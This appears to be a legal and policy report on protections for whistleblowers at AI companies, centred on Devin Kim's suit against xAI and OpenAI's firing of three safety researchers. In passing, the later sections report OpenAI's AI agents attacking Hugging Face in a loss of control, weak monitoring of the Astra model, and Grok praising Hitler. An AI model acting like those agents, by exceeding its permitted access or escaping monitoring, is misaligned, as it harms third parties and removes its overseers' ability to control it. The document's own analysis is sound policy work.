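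Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's case against OpenAI in February 2026. She said xAI had shown no misconduct by OpenAI and had only pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time. xAI tried again with new allegations about how OpenAI had recruited Li. On 15 June Lin dismissed those too and did not allow another attempt, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She treated questions about a candidate's past projects as a routine part of hiring. If asking them were enough for liability, almost any employer that interviewed an experienced engineer would be at risk.

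The ruling closely fits Gilson's account of trade-secret law. When several researchers leave one lab for another at about the same time, the timing alone does not give their old employer a case. But the ruling protects the company that hires them more than it protects the researchers. xAI sued Li separately, and an individual engineer has far less money for lawyers than OpenAI. A researcher who leaves over safety should take nothing with her, including documents she thinks would prove her point.

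### Google DeepMind in London

English courts enforce non-competes that are no wider than an employer reasonably needs to protect its business. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using them for some staff in Britain. Former employees described terms of six months for researchers who worked on its Gemini models and up to a year for some senior researchers. The company kept paying people during these periods. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that staff contacted him every week in despair over how to escape. Google said it used non-competes selectively and that its contracts were in line with the market.

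A researcher who is paid not to work for a year will miss several generations of models, and a rival that needs her now may hire someone else. She therefore has less leverage when she threatens to leave than a colleague in Google's Californian offices, who could go to OpenAI next week.

Nobody has compared how often the two groups raise safety concerns, or how their managers respond. DeepMind's terms also would not have prevented a resignation like Coxon's, since a researcher in London can leave AI altogether and say why, within the limits of her confidentiality agreement. Non-competes mainly restrict people who want to continue their work somewhere they trust more, which probably describes most safety researchers.

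### What holds people, and where they go

Shares also give people a reason to stay at Californian companies. Suppose an AI company grants a researcher $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If she resigns after one year, she gives up $3 million, or $9 million if the company has tripled in value. OpenAI's old exit agreements went further by putting vested shares at risk, but ordinary vesting is lawful and can influence employees nearly as much.

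Aran argues in *Beyond Covenants Not to Compete* that explanations of worker mobility in Silicon Valley have overlooked equity pay, which keeps workers at some companies but not others. Shares in a failing startup give employees no reason to stay, but almost everyone may stay if the company's value keeps rising. The most successful AI companies, whose safety decisions matter most, are therefore the ones that employees find hardest to leave.

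Equity also affects where people go. A rival lab that wants a researcher enough can replace the shares she gives up, but a university, nonprofit or government agency almost never can. Together, California's law and the industry's pay make it much cheaper for her to move to another developer than to an organisation that might supervise developers.

Employees who resign over safety can make the next dispute harder for their remaining colleagues to win. If five people on a safety team of twelve resign in protest, the seven who remain have fewer allies, and the company chooses the replacements. It may prefer candidates who are less likely to object, or close the team, as OpenAI did. The people who leave may do more good elsewhere, as Anthropic's founders arguably did, but they leave fewer critics inside a company they have judged to be unsafe.

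People who change labs also take knowledge with them, and most are not leaving in protest. In January 2026 OpenAI hired Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz from Thinking Machines Lab, the startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati's AI Startup* (2026). Gilson praised job-hopping because it spreads tacit knowledge between competitors. In AI, some of that knowledge is about testing models and making them safer, and it is good for that to spread. Much of the rest is about making models more powerful, and a researcher may take it to a less careful company.

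Employees' freedom to leave can hurt cautious developers as well as reckless ones. A developer that delayed a release for six months of extra testing might lose its most impatient engineers to a competitor, and California law would protect their right to go.

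## The case for keeping sensitive information inside the company or with government

California law lets a researcher take her skills to a competitor, but not her employer's documents. AI developers, and some lawyers who otherwise favour whistleblowers, want a similar limit on warnings about danger. An employee would be protected if she raised a concern inside the company or with a public authority, but not if she gave sensitive material to a journalist, a campaign group or a private research organisation. California's two whistleblower laws already set roughly this limit, and there are good reasons for it.

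### Why a leak can do harm

The case for confidentiality is clearest for model weights, because anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model without its developer's filters or monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The developer cannot get the copy back. Details of a company's security, such as which accounts can reach the weights, would help a thief obtain them. Training methods are less dangerous in themselves, but they could help a careless company or a hostile government build a comparable model sooner.

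The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let companies steal each other's weights and algorithms by hiring someone with access to them. An engineer leaving for a competitor could copy the files and say she was worried about safety. Companies fear this kind of theft, as xAI's lawsuits over staff who left for OpenAI show. The Institute adds that publishing information about a dangerous capability could make it easier for criminals or foreign powers to reproduce it.

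Employees also make mistakes. A safety evaluator may see a frightening test result without knowing that another team has since fixed the problem. Whistleblower law rightly protects her if her mistake was reasonable. If she reports to the Attorney General, her mistake wastes a little of some officials' time. If she gives a newspaper the exact requests that got a model to explain how to make a virus, nobody can withdraw them after publication, and they are just as useful to a criminal even if she misjudged the company. This is probably the best argument for limits on public disclosure, because it holds even if most whistleblowers are careful and correct.

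Private recipients have no general duty to act in the public interest or to keep what they receive secure, and a newspaper has a reason to publish it. The Attorney General at least has to consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on.

But most warnings don't require revealing secrets. An employee can say that her company skipped a test, or that its filter often fails, without disclosing weights, passwords or training methods. The danger of leaks is a better reason to restrict what people disclose than to restrict whom they tell, yet SB 53 restricts whom they tell. A covered employee may send the Attorney General confidential test data, but she has no protection if she tells a newspaper, without revealing any secrets, that next week's release is dangerous.

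### What industry groups told legislators

Three trade groups, CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, raised trade secrets and security in their September 2025 letter on SB 53, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced. But they were writing about the companies' own filings. They feared that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the risk summaries that large developers must send to the Office of Emergency Services, and wrote that without "ironclad safeguards" the transparency rules could make people less safe. They also quoted the *California Report*'s advice to disclose specific vulnerabilities carefully, giving advance notice to those who can fix them.

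Opponents of the whistleblower chapter mostly argued that existing law was good enough and that the bill's terms were too subjective. They pointed to section 6310 of the Labor Code, which protects people who report unsafe working conditions. That section would hardly help an engineer who feared that a model might teach someone to make a weapon.

SB 1047 would have let employees report a developer's noncompliance to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. The three groups recalled their position on that bill in the 2025 letter, discussing its treatment of small developers, but did not mention whistleblowers. Companies reportedly made the argument about proprietary information more forcefully in private, but their public letters contain little evidence that confidential reports to government would put secrets at risk.

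### The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act already gives immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or a government official to report a suspected violation of law (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). The disclosure may reach the official "either directly or indirectly". The immunity also covers secrets in court papers filed under seal, which helps an employee who sues over retaliation and needs confidential documents to prove her case. It protects contractors as well as employees, so a self-employed red-teamer could show his lawyer evidence of a crime without being liable for disclosing the trade secret, even though California's whistleblower laws wouldn't stop the company from ending his contract.

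The largest gap concerns dangers that break no law. If a covered employee sends the Attorney General confidential test results about a lawful but catastrophic risk, SB 53 forbids her employer to fire her for it. But the federal immunity does not apply because she isn't reporting a suspected violation, so the company might still sue her for disclosing a trade secret. She could argue that the lawsuit was retaliation, and a California judge might well agree. Still, SB 53 is a state law and cannot remove a company's right to bring a federal claim, so she would be taking a risk that isn't apparent from the governor's description of the act.

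The immunity also does not expressly cover a claim that an employee broke her confidentiality agreement. SB 53 bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, but other employees may have to rely on a judge to refuse to enforce their agreements. The Institute notes that judges sometimes do, but that the agreements can still deter people from reporting.

The Institute suggests that legislators could close the first gap without protecting leaks by protecting reports of dangers that break no law, if those reports go to a designated government office experienced in handling sensitive information. In 2025 the Institute thought the natural choice was the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was then responsible for collecting information from frontier developers. Such an office could also employ people who understand the reports.

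Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act similarly protects warnings about dangers that break no law if they go to appropriate officials or to people inside the company, a limit Bullock and Arnold call sensible. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and describes this as the proposal's best chance of a vote.

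### What the companies promise

Developers can protect more people than the law requires, and some say they do. The table shows companies' policies as of January 2026. Its scores, out of 10, come from the AI Safety Index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. They measure whether a company has said publicly that its confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements don't prevent staff from blowing the whistle on safety.

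| Company | Whistleblowing policy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Published in full | 7 |
| Anthropic | Published in part | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | Not published in full | 7 |
| xAI | Not published | 0 |

The score AIWI reports for Google covers the whole company. xAI's score of zero is based on what it has disclosed publicly, so its actual contracts may be better.

In its January 2026 Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) promises considerably more than California law requires. The policy covers contractors, interns and anyone else who provides services to the company. They may raise any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, with no minimum number of casualties. They may also go to an outside authority without telling OpenAI first, and the policy lists the California Attorney General's hotline for reporting "potentially catastrophic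 safety issues".

Suppose the pre-training engineer and the red-team contractor from the earlier example worked for OpenAI. If they told the Attorney General about a dangerous but lawful release, neither state law would clearly protect them, but OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy would forbid retaliation against both. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies.

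AIWI warns that the company's ban on retaliation may be voluntary rather than legally binding, so employees might not be able to enforce it. California judges sometimes treat an employer's written policies as part of the employment contract, but a signed agreement that the job is at-will usually defeats that argument. The company can also change its policy whenever it likes.

Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute (2025) had recorded the entire policy as non-public. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the published part covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. That part adds less than it would have a few months earlier, because section 1102.5 now protects any employee who reports that a large developer has broken its published safety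 framework. Anthropic's statement that its agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing is more useful, since an employee may have a safety concern without suspecting any violation.

xAI also has a policy, but in July 2025 it told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it kept the document private because it "only applies to xAI employees". That is a weak reason. Someone deciding whether to work there would want to read it first, and nobody outside can check whether it complies with SB 53.

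### Problems with relying on companies and officials

Critics reply that a company decides what counts as confidential, and can apply the label to an embarrassing email as well as to model weights. OpenAI's policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct, but it does not spell out which conversations with outside experts need authorisation, even though safety researchers have such conversations as part of their jobs. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, asked the company to set out clearly how staff may work with external safety organisations. The three wrote it after OpenAI dismissed them in a dispute over sensitive information. A clear rule would also protect the company's secrets better, because staff who have to guess what they may share will sometimes guess wrong.

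An internal report may also end up with the people it criticises. When someone at OpenAI escalates a safety concern, the compliance team considers whether the right decision-makers acted on sufficient information. This is a good test if an alarming result never reached them, but it is nearly useless if they read the result and released the model anyway. The team may then refer the concern to senior leadership, who may have made the decision, or to a safety committee of the board. OpenAI's policy says this process "is not considered a formal investigation".

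SB 53 fixes some of this for covered employees by requiring monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. For people who raise safety concerns anonymously, OpenAI's policy promises only that the compliance team will follow up and tell them when its review has ended. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends going further and making internal channels independent of executives and the legal team, preferably under the board's control. If company lawyers run an investigation, the company may later invoke attorney-client privilege to try to withhold the findings from an employee who sues.

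Reporting to government avoids these conflicts of interest, but officials may not understand the report or have the power to act on it. Ganz and Koch say that the main deterrent to potential whistleblowers is the belief that nothing will happen. They recommend deadlines like those in the EU, where authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. SB 53 sets no such deadlines for the Attorney General, so a covered employee could wait indefinitely for an answer while the model she reported remained on sale.

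The EU protects disclosure to the press as a last resort. An appendix to OpenAI's policy explains this protection to European staff, although the main text lists media leaks as misconduct. OpenAI can evidently operate under such a rule, but Europe is a weak test because most of the company's research staff work in the United States.

Ganz and Koch, who otherwise want much stronger protections, do not recommend this rule for the United States because they consider it unprecedented there. That is broadly right for private companies, but the federal Whistleblower Protection Act can protect government employees who go to the press, even over security matters. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was taking marshals off some overnight flights during a hijacking alert. American law therefore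 already protects some public warnings about security, and a legislature could adapt it by excluding disclosures of model weights, security details and instructions for causing harm.

### Approved evaluators as protected recipients

A compromise would be to let employees safely report to approved outside evaluators as well. Evaluators are organisations that test models for dangers, such as METR or Apollo Research. To be approved, they would have to meet the state's standards for security and independence, and they could not publish what they received. The 2024 "right to warn" letter similarly asked companies to allow anonymous reports to an independent expert body.

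Evaluators could supply the expertise that officials lack. A safety researcher could show METR a test result and learn within days whether her fear was reasonable. If it was, METR could help her explain it to the Attorney General, and if not, she could drop it without involving officials.

Developers would also find it hard to argue that every private organisation is too risky to trust, because they are giving some of them access. Anthropic has pledged to embed independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo, for a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;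 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had described. Because an embedded evaluator sees what its agreement with the company allows, an employee with a legal right to approach it could point out what it hadn't been shown.

Somebody would have to approve the evaluators, and that would be contentious. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a potential catastrophe. California could start with auditors registered under AB 1405, but a firm fit to audit hiring software isn't necessarily fit to hold secrets about a frontier model. Evaluators also find it difficult to be independent because they need developers' cooperation to access unreleased models. One that acted on an employee's report might not be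 invited back.

The federal immunity is a further obstacle because it covers only disclosures to officials and lawyers, and California cannot extend it to a private evaluator. An employee who spoke to an evaluator might keep her job under a new state law but still face a federal trade-secret claim.

The state might avoid this by hiring the evaluators itself. If METR received reports on behalf of the Attorney General, an employee who suspected a violation could argue that she had disclosed the secret "indirectly" to a government official, which the immunity allows. The Attorney General would get expert help, and the evaluator would not depend on the developer for that work. An employee who reported a danger that broke no law would still lack the immunity, and only Congress can extend it to her.

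AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. This avoids most of the security problem, and it may be enough for someone who wants to know whether a type of test result is alarming. It is much less useful if the answer depends on the specific result.

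## How the protections have fared in disputes at xAI and OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI fired an engineer who had spent months warning its leaders about its chatbot, Grok. A year later OpenAI fired three members of its safety team and accused them of mishandling sensitive information. The xAI engineer has sued under section 1102.5. The three from OpenAI do not appear to have sued, and no judge seems to have decided yet whether California's whistleblower law protected any of the four.

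### Devin Kim's account of his firing

Devin Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026, shortly before SpaceX's planned sale of shares to the public. His account comes from the *Complaint* (2026) filed by his lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight. Its claims are allegations, not court findings, and xAI may dispute any of them.

Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. In December the company promoted him to lead its research tools, and he began reporting to co-founder Jimmy Ba. That month he started complaining that xAI put too few resources into safety. In January 2025 he warned Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, that Grok might give people usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons, and he raised similar concerns with Ba. Kim alleges that Ba replied to such warnings with "AI safety is useless".

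In June 2025 Kim and Hendrycks began studying whether Grok was politically biased and whether it treated racial groups differently. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Kim moved to the safety team full time that month. By August he had written a report on discrimination in the model. He sent it to xAI's legal department, Ba received a copy, and Kim later presented the findings to Elon Musk.

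Kim gave Musk another update on Friday 12 September, and he and Hendrycks planned a demonstration for around the following week. On Monday evening, Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him the safety project was "not working out", and fired him. Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that Ba had no basis for firing him. According to Kim, Hendrycks argued with Ba again that night and found that Ba kept changing his reason.

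Kim makes five claims:

- retaliation under section 1102.5;
- retaliation under section 98.6, the Labor Code's general ban on punishing employees for using their rights;
- wrongful termination in violation of public policy;
- unfair competition, on the theory that an unlawful firing is also an unlawful business practice;
- breach of the promise of good faith that the law reads into every contract, because xAI allegedly fired him partly to stop his shares from vesting.

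He wants lost pay and benefits, damages for emotional distress, and punitive damages. The lawsuit doesn't specifically ask for reinstatement, although he messaged Musk on the night of his firing to ask for his job back and got no reply. It also doesn't specifically ask for the $10,000 penalty under section 1102.5. An early employee's shares in an AI company could easily be worth so much that the penalty would hardly matter.

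### The laws Kim says xAI put at risk

Ba fired Kim two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, so Kim cannot use the new right to report a catastrophic risk that doesn't involve breaking the law. He has to show that he had reasonable cause to believe his warnings revealed a violation of the law as it stood in 2025, which will probably be the hardest part of his case.

For the warnings about weapons, Kim's lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight cite 18 U.S.C. § 842(p)(2)(B), a federal statute that makes it a crime to give someone information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use it for a federal crime of violence. They describe the problem as Grok giving such information to users whom xAI "knew or had reason to know" were planning violence. But the statute requires actual knowledge, which a company that answers millions of strangers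 through a chatbot will seldom have. Kim also warned about what Grok might do, and he doesn't allege that anyone had used it to build a weapon.

None of this automatically defeats Kim's claim, because an employee can be wrong about the law and still be protected. A judge might well accept that an engineer without legal training could reasonably think it illegal to hand out instructions for making anthrax. But a judge could also decide that Kim had described a danger and that his lawyers found a statute for it afterwards. If judges take the second view, section 1102.5 will give little protection to people who warn about what a model might help someone do.

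Kim had more evidence for his warnings about racial bias, including test results and a written report, but the law he cites for them is weak. Under section 11549.63 of California's Government Code, no one "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI systems. The word "should" suggests a statement of policy rather than a rule that a company can break. Kim's lawyers do not cite the Unruh Civil Rights Act, the state law that forbids businesses to discriminate among their customers, though it looks like an obvious candidate. Nor do they describe anyone who lost a job, a loan or a service because of Grok's bias. American law also protects a great deal of repugnant speech, which may include a chatbot's praise of Hitler.

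The consumer protection laws fit Kim's case better. California's Unfair Competition Law and Consumers Legal Remedies Act forbid companies to mislead customers about what they sell. Kim says he believed xAI was telling consumers that Grok was safe, unbiased and accurate when it was none of these. If xAI did advertise Grok that way, a test result that contradicted the advertising would be information about a violation, even if Kim never mentioned advertising to his boss. xAI would reply that he complained about the model, not its marketing, and that "unbiased" is too vague to be false. Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI also relies on the Unfair Competition Law, and a win for him would strengthen Kim's argument.

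Kim's most serious allegation of deliberate law-breaking may not help him. He says that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model, Grok Code 1, to avoid testing that EU rules required, and that Musk had to intervene. Grok Code 1 appears to be the model whose score on the MASK honesty test was far outside xAI's own limit. But section 1102.5 covers violations of American law, and Kim doesn't say that he reported the incident to anyone.

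The wrongful termination claim rests partly on the Labor Code's policy of protecting whistleblowers, and that part depends on the same question as the first two claims. The other part rests on the Government Code's statement about AI, which also mentions guardrails against bioterrorism. If a judge accepted that statement as a fundamental public policy, Kim could win without proving that xAI had violated a specific statute. That would help other AI employees considerably, but California judges usually want a firmer rule than a statement of what "should" happen.

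### What each side must prove

Kim should have little trouble showing that he told the right people. He shared his findings with Ba, his manager; Musk, who ran the company; and Lily Lim, then its head of legal. Section 1102.5 covers reports to all three. A law firm's page, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, suggests that a victory for Kim could reinforce the protection of employees who complain internally. The statute already protects them explicitly, so a victory would be more useful for showing which safety warnings count as reports of a violation.

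Kim then has to show that his reports contributed to the firing. The timing helps him, since Ba acted one working day after Kim's update to Musk and around the time of the planned demonstration. Ba's alleged remarks about safety would help too. Hendrycks could be an excellent witness, because he heard part of the dismissal and could testify about the reasons Ba later gave him.

But Kim had been complaining since December 2024, and xAI kept him for nine months and let him join the safety team. By Kim's own account, Musk also wanted proper safety testing and doubted how well Ba understood the company's evaluations, so xAI could argue that it had no reason to fire Kim for giving its chief executive information he wanted. Kim answers that Ba made the decision and had been ignoring Musk's instructions. A company is generally responsible when a manager uses his authority to retaliate, even against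 the chief executive's wishes.

If Kim proves that much, xAI must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway for legitimate reasons. Ba's alleged explanation makes this harder, because Kim's latest reports came out of the same project that was "not working out". xAI would have to separate the quality of his work from the content of his warnings, preferably with criticism that managers wrote down before September. Kim's claim about his shares doesn't weaken his case, because retaliation only has to be one of the reasons for the firing, and keeping his equity would hardly count as a legitimate one.

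Kim's lawyers also pleaded section 98.6. His report in August and his update in September both fall within the section's 90-day presumption of retaliation, although xAI could rebut the presumption fairly easily.

Kim has asked for a jury. If his contract contains an arbitration clause, xAI could ask the judge to send the dispute to a private arbitrator, but it isn't clear whether he signed one or whether xAI has made such a request. At least one former employee seems to have gone to arbitration. OpenAI (2025), defending itself against xAI's trade-secrets lawsuit, told the court that a former xAI finance employee had recently filed an arbitration demand describing unlawful activity at the company. This is weak evidence about Kim's contract because it comes from xAI's opponent and concerns someone in a different job.

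An arbitrator could award Kim damages, but the decision would probably stay private and would not bind any court. A jury's verdict would be public but would not bind other courts either. Only an appeal could settle whether section 1102.5 covers warnings like Kim's, and that could take years.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and that Wang was a program manager on the safety team. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently.

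OpenAI has explained the dismissals only in general terms. In a public statement on 9 October, it said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and it did not link the firings to METR or Hugging Face.

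The three researchers give different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak says the company told him, verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI gave her that access for recruiting, and the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

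Much of the dispute concerns what the three safety researchers fired by OpenAI told outsiders. According to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026), OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs. Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the information at issue includes details of the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

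The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, which they published on 8 October, they also denied telling The Information about problems with monitoring the company's Astra model. They wrote that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. That supports their denial, but Balesni may have honestly thought the remaining material was harmless while OpenAI considered it confidential.

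Disappearing messages make the disagreement hard to resolve. If the chats are gone, OpenAI and the researchers may both be unable to prove what the researchers did or didn't say. Many people use the setting out of habit, so using it is poor evidence of a leak by itself. Doing so could still break a company rule about keeping records of work conversations.

### Why the outside conversations had no protection

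Representative Greg Casar said the dismissals looked like OpenAI "firing whistleblowers". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who has argued for stronger whistleblower laws, was more doubtful. In a post that Nolan quotes, he wrote that the law protects Californians who disclose information to government, to law enforcement or within their company, but not to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He took no view on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three, because he didn't know what they had shared or with whom.

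He is right about California's two main whistleblower laws. According to Nolan, OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research in for six days after the attack. That doesn't change the answer, because a company's permission to talk to outsiders makes it harder to call the conversation a leak but does not create a whistleblower's right to have it.

Korbak's statement that talking to METR was his job may therefore help him less in court than in public. It could show that OpenAI's reason for firing him was unfair or untrue. But an employee who proves that her employer lied about why it fired her must still connect the firing to a report that the law covers.

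Whether the law should protect these conversations depends partly on disputed facts. If the researchers gave Greenblatt model designs or a map of OpenAI's infrastructure, they came close to the disclosure that defenders of confidentiality fear most. If they discussed only whether OpenAI could still monitor its models, without technical details, the security argument against protecting them is much weaker. Bullock's general position is reasonable for the first kind of conversation, but it leaves staff unprotected in the second.

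### Whether their internal complaints could support a claim

The researchers' letter to the oversight groups cannot support a claim, because they published it a week after news of the dismissals. They could still have a claim, but only if they had also raised concerns inside OpenAI before it fired them, either with a manager or with another covered employee who had authority to investigate.

Assuming the three worked in California, they would be better placed than Kim was, because SB 53 was in force and OpenAI is a large frontier developer. Korbak and Balesni were probably covered employees, since they had helped investigate a serious loss of control over AI agents. Whether Wang was covered would depend on what she managed. A covered employee could claim protection for reporting that OpenAI was breaking its safety framework or for warning about a catastrophic risk, even a lawful one.

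The public accounts don't establish that any of them made such a report. Balesni worked on commitments to keep models monitorable, and may well have argued with colleagues about whether OpenAI was meeting them. But arguing for more caution is not necessarily reporting a violation or a catastrophic risk. His phrase "fired for prioritizing safety" is a moral complaint, and to turn it into a legal claim, a lawyer would need the dates, recipients and content of particular messages.

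Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to fire someone because it believes she may go to the authorities. Korbak knew a great deal about the Hugging Face attack, and Bonta served his subpoena on OpenAI around the time of the dismissals. If OpenAI fired Korbak to keep him from helping the state's investigators, he would have a strong claim. The timing alone doesn't establish that motive, and the researchers' published explanations concern METR, an executive's email and safety priorities, not the subpoena.

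If one of them did find a protected report from August, section 98.6 would create a presumption of retaliation, because any report about the July attack would fall within 90 days of the dismissals. OpenAI would respond that it fired her for breaching its information policies. Under section 1102.5, once she had shown that the report contributed to the firing, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired her for the breach alone.

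OpenAI might manage that if it had dismissed other people for similar breaches and could document its investigation. It would probably also have to give specific reasons for each dismissal, which it has avoided doing in public. Those reasons could be more persuasive than the researchers' supporters expect. Free Press Journal notes that the firings came after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room, so the company had reason to worry about its secrets regardless of its views on safety research.

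The researchers still have most of a year to complain to the Labor Commissioner under the older laws. But an injunction under SB 53 is probably most useful in the first weeks, before the company reassigns an employee's work and she finds another job.

### The letter from House Democrats

On 29 October Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the firing of what they called "apparent whistleblowers". According to Constantin, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. They wanted the company to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November.

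OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. The letter was a request, not a subpoena, and the company had already answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August. Casar's office called that answer "insufficient" because OpenAI had not released the activity logs he wanted. Such a letter can embarrass a company, but it gives a dismissed employee no enforceable rights.

The lawmakers also wrote, citing the New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep the releases on schedule. The employees' warning fits California's rules much better than the Signal chats do. The lawmakers didn't say that either employee was among the three whom OpenAI later fired.

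These employees took their concern to people with authority over them or over the problem, which both laws allow. Their legal protection would depend on whether poor monitoring broke OpenAI's safety framework or created a catastrophic risk. The law could have protected them from punishment for the warning, but it could not make the executives slow down. Their concern seems to have been valid. On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead.

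### The subject of the warning and its recipient

Kim told his managers, so his case depends on whether he warned them about something illegal. In the OpenAI dispute, the subject matter could easily have qualified under SB 53, but the conversations that drew the company's attention were with outsiders.

SB 53 would have solved only part of Kim's problem. Once he had joined the safety team full time, he was probably the kind of employee it covers, and he could have warned Ba about biological weapons without identifying a statute that xAI was violating. But he gave his January warning while he was running research tools, when his coverage would have been much less certain. SB 53's list of weapons also omits ordinary bombs. His last and best-documented report was about racial bias, which is not a catastrophic risk under the act, so he would still have needed section 1102.5 for it.

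Under existing law, the solution for Korbak and his colleagues would have been to take any evidence of a broken safety framework to the Attorney General rather than to an outsider like Greenblatt. Kim's case would have been much weaker if he had sent his bias report to METR instead of xAI's legal department.

The rule on recipients is easier for employees to follow because they can look it up. Kim had no way to look up whether a judge would treat a biased chatbot as a violation of consumer law. But the rule is harder to follow for safety staff who work with outside evaluators every week, especially if the company later objects to how they worked with them.

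A legislature would have to fix the two problems separately. A rule like New York's section 740 would probably have covered Kim's warnings about biological weapons, but not messages to Redwood Research. A law that let employees report to approved evaluators might have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, depending on what he disclosed. Under that law, though, Kim would still have had to name the law he thought xAI was breaking.

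## Whether protected employees speak up and companies respond

California's protections make AI safer only if employees use them, somebody acts on what they report, and companies take more care because employees might report them. SB 53 is less than a year old, and nobody seems to have measured its effects yet. Economists have studied whistleblowing in fields where misconduct is easier to count, such as accounting and workplace safety. The evidence from AI is limited to a few surveys and one warning whose outcome is fairly well known.

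### Whether protection gets people to report

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%, which is good evidence that insiders catch things that professional watchdogs miss. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that the company had responded by firing them, pushing them out or significantly changing their duties.

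The study suggests that legal protection alone may not lead more employees to expose fraud. Dyck and his colleagues found no rise in the share of frauds exposed by employees after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned retaliation against employees of public companies who report fraud. Financial rewards seemed to matter more. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. Health-care fraud often cheats the government, and the federal False Claims Act lets a person who exposes such fraud sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

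The study covers only frauds that somebody exposed, so it can't show how many employees knew of a fraud and kept quiet. It is also more relevant to an AI company that lies about a safety test, which is much like fraud, than to one that releases a dangerous model without deceiving anyone. In the second case, employees have no obvious victim to point to until something goes wrong.

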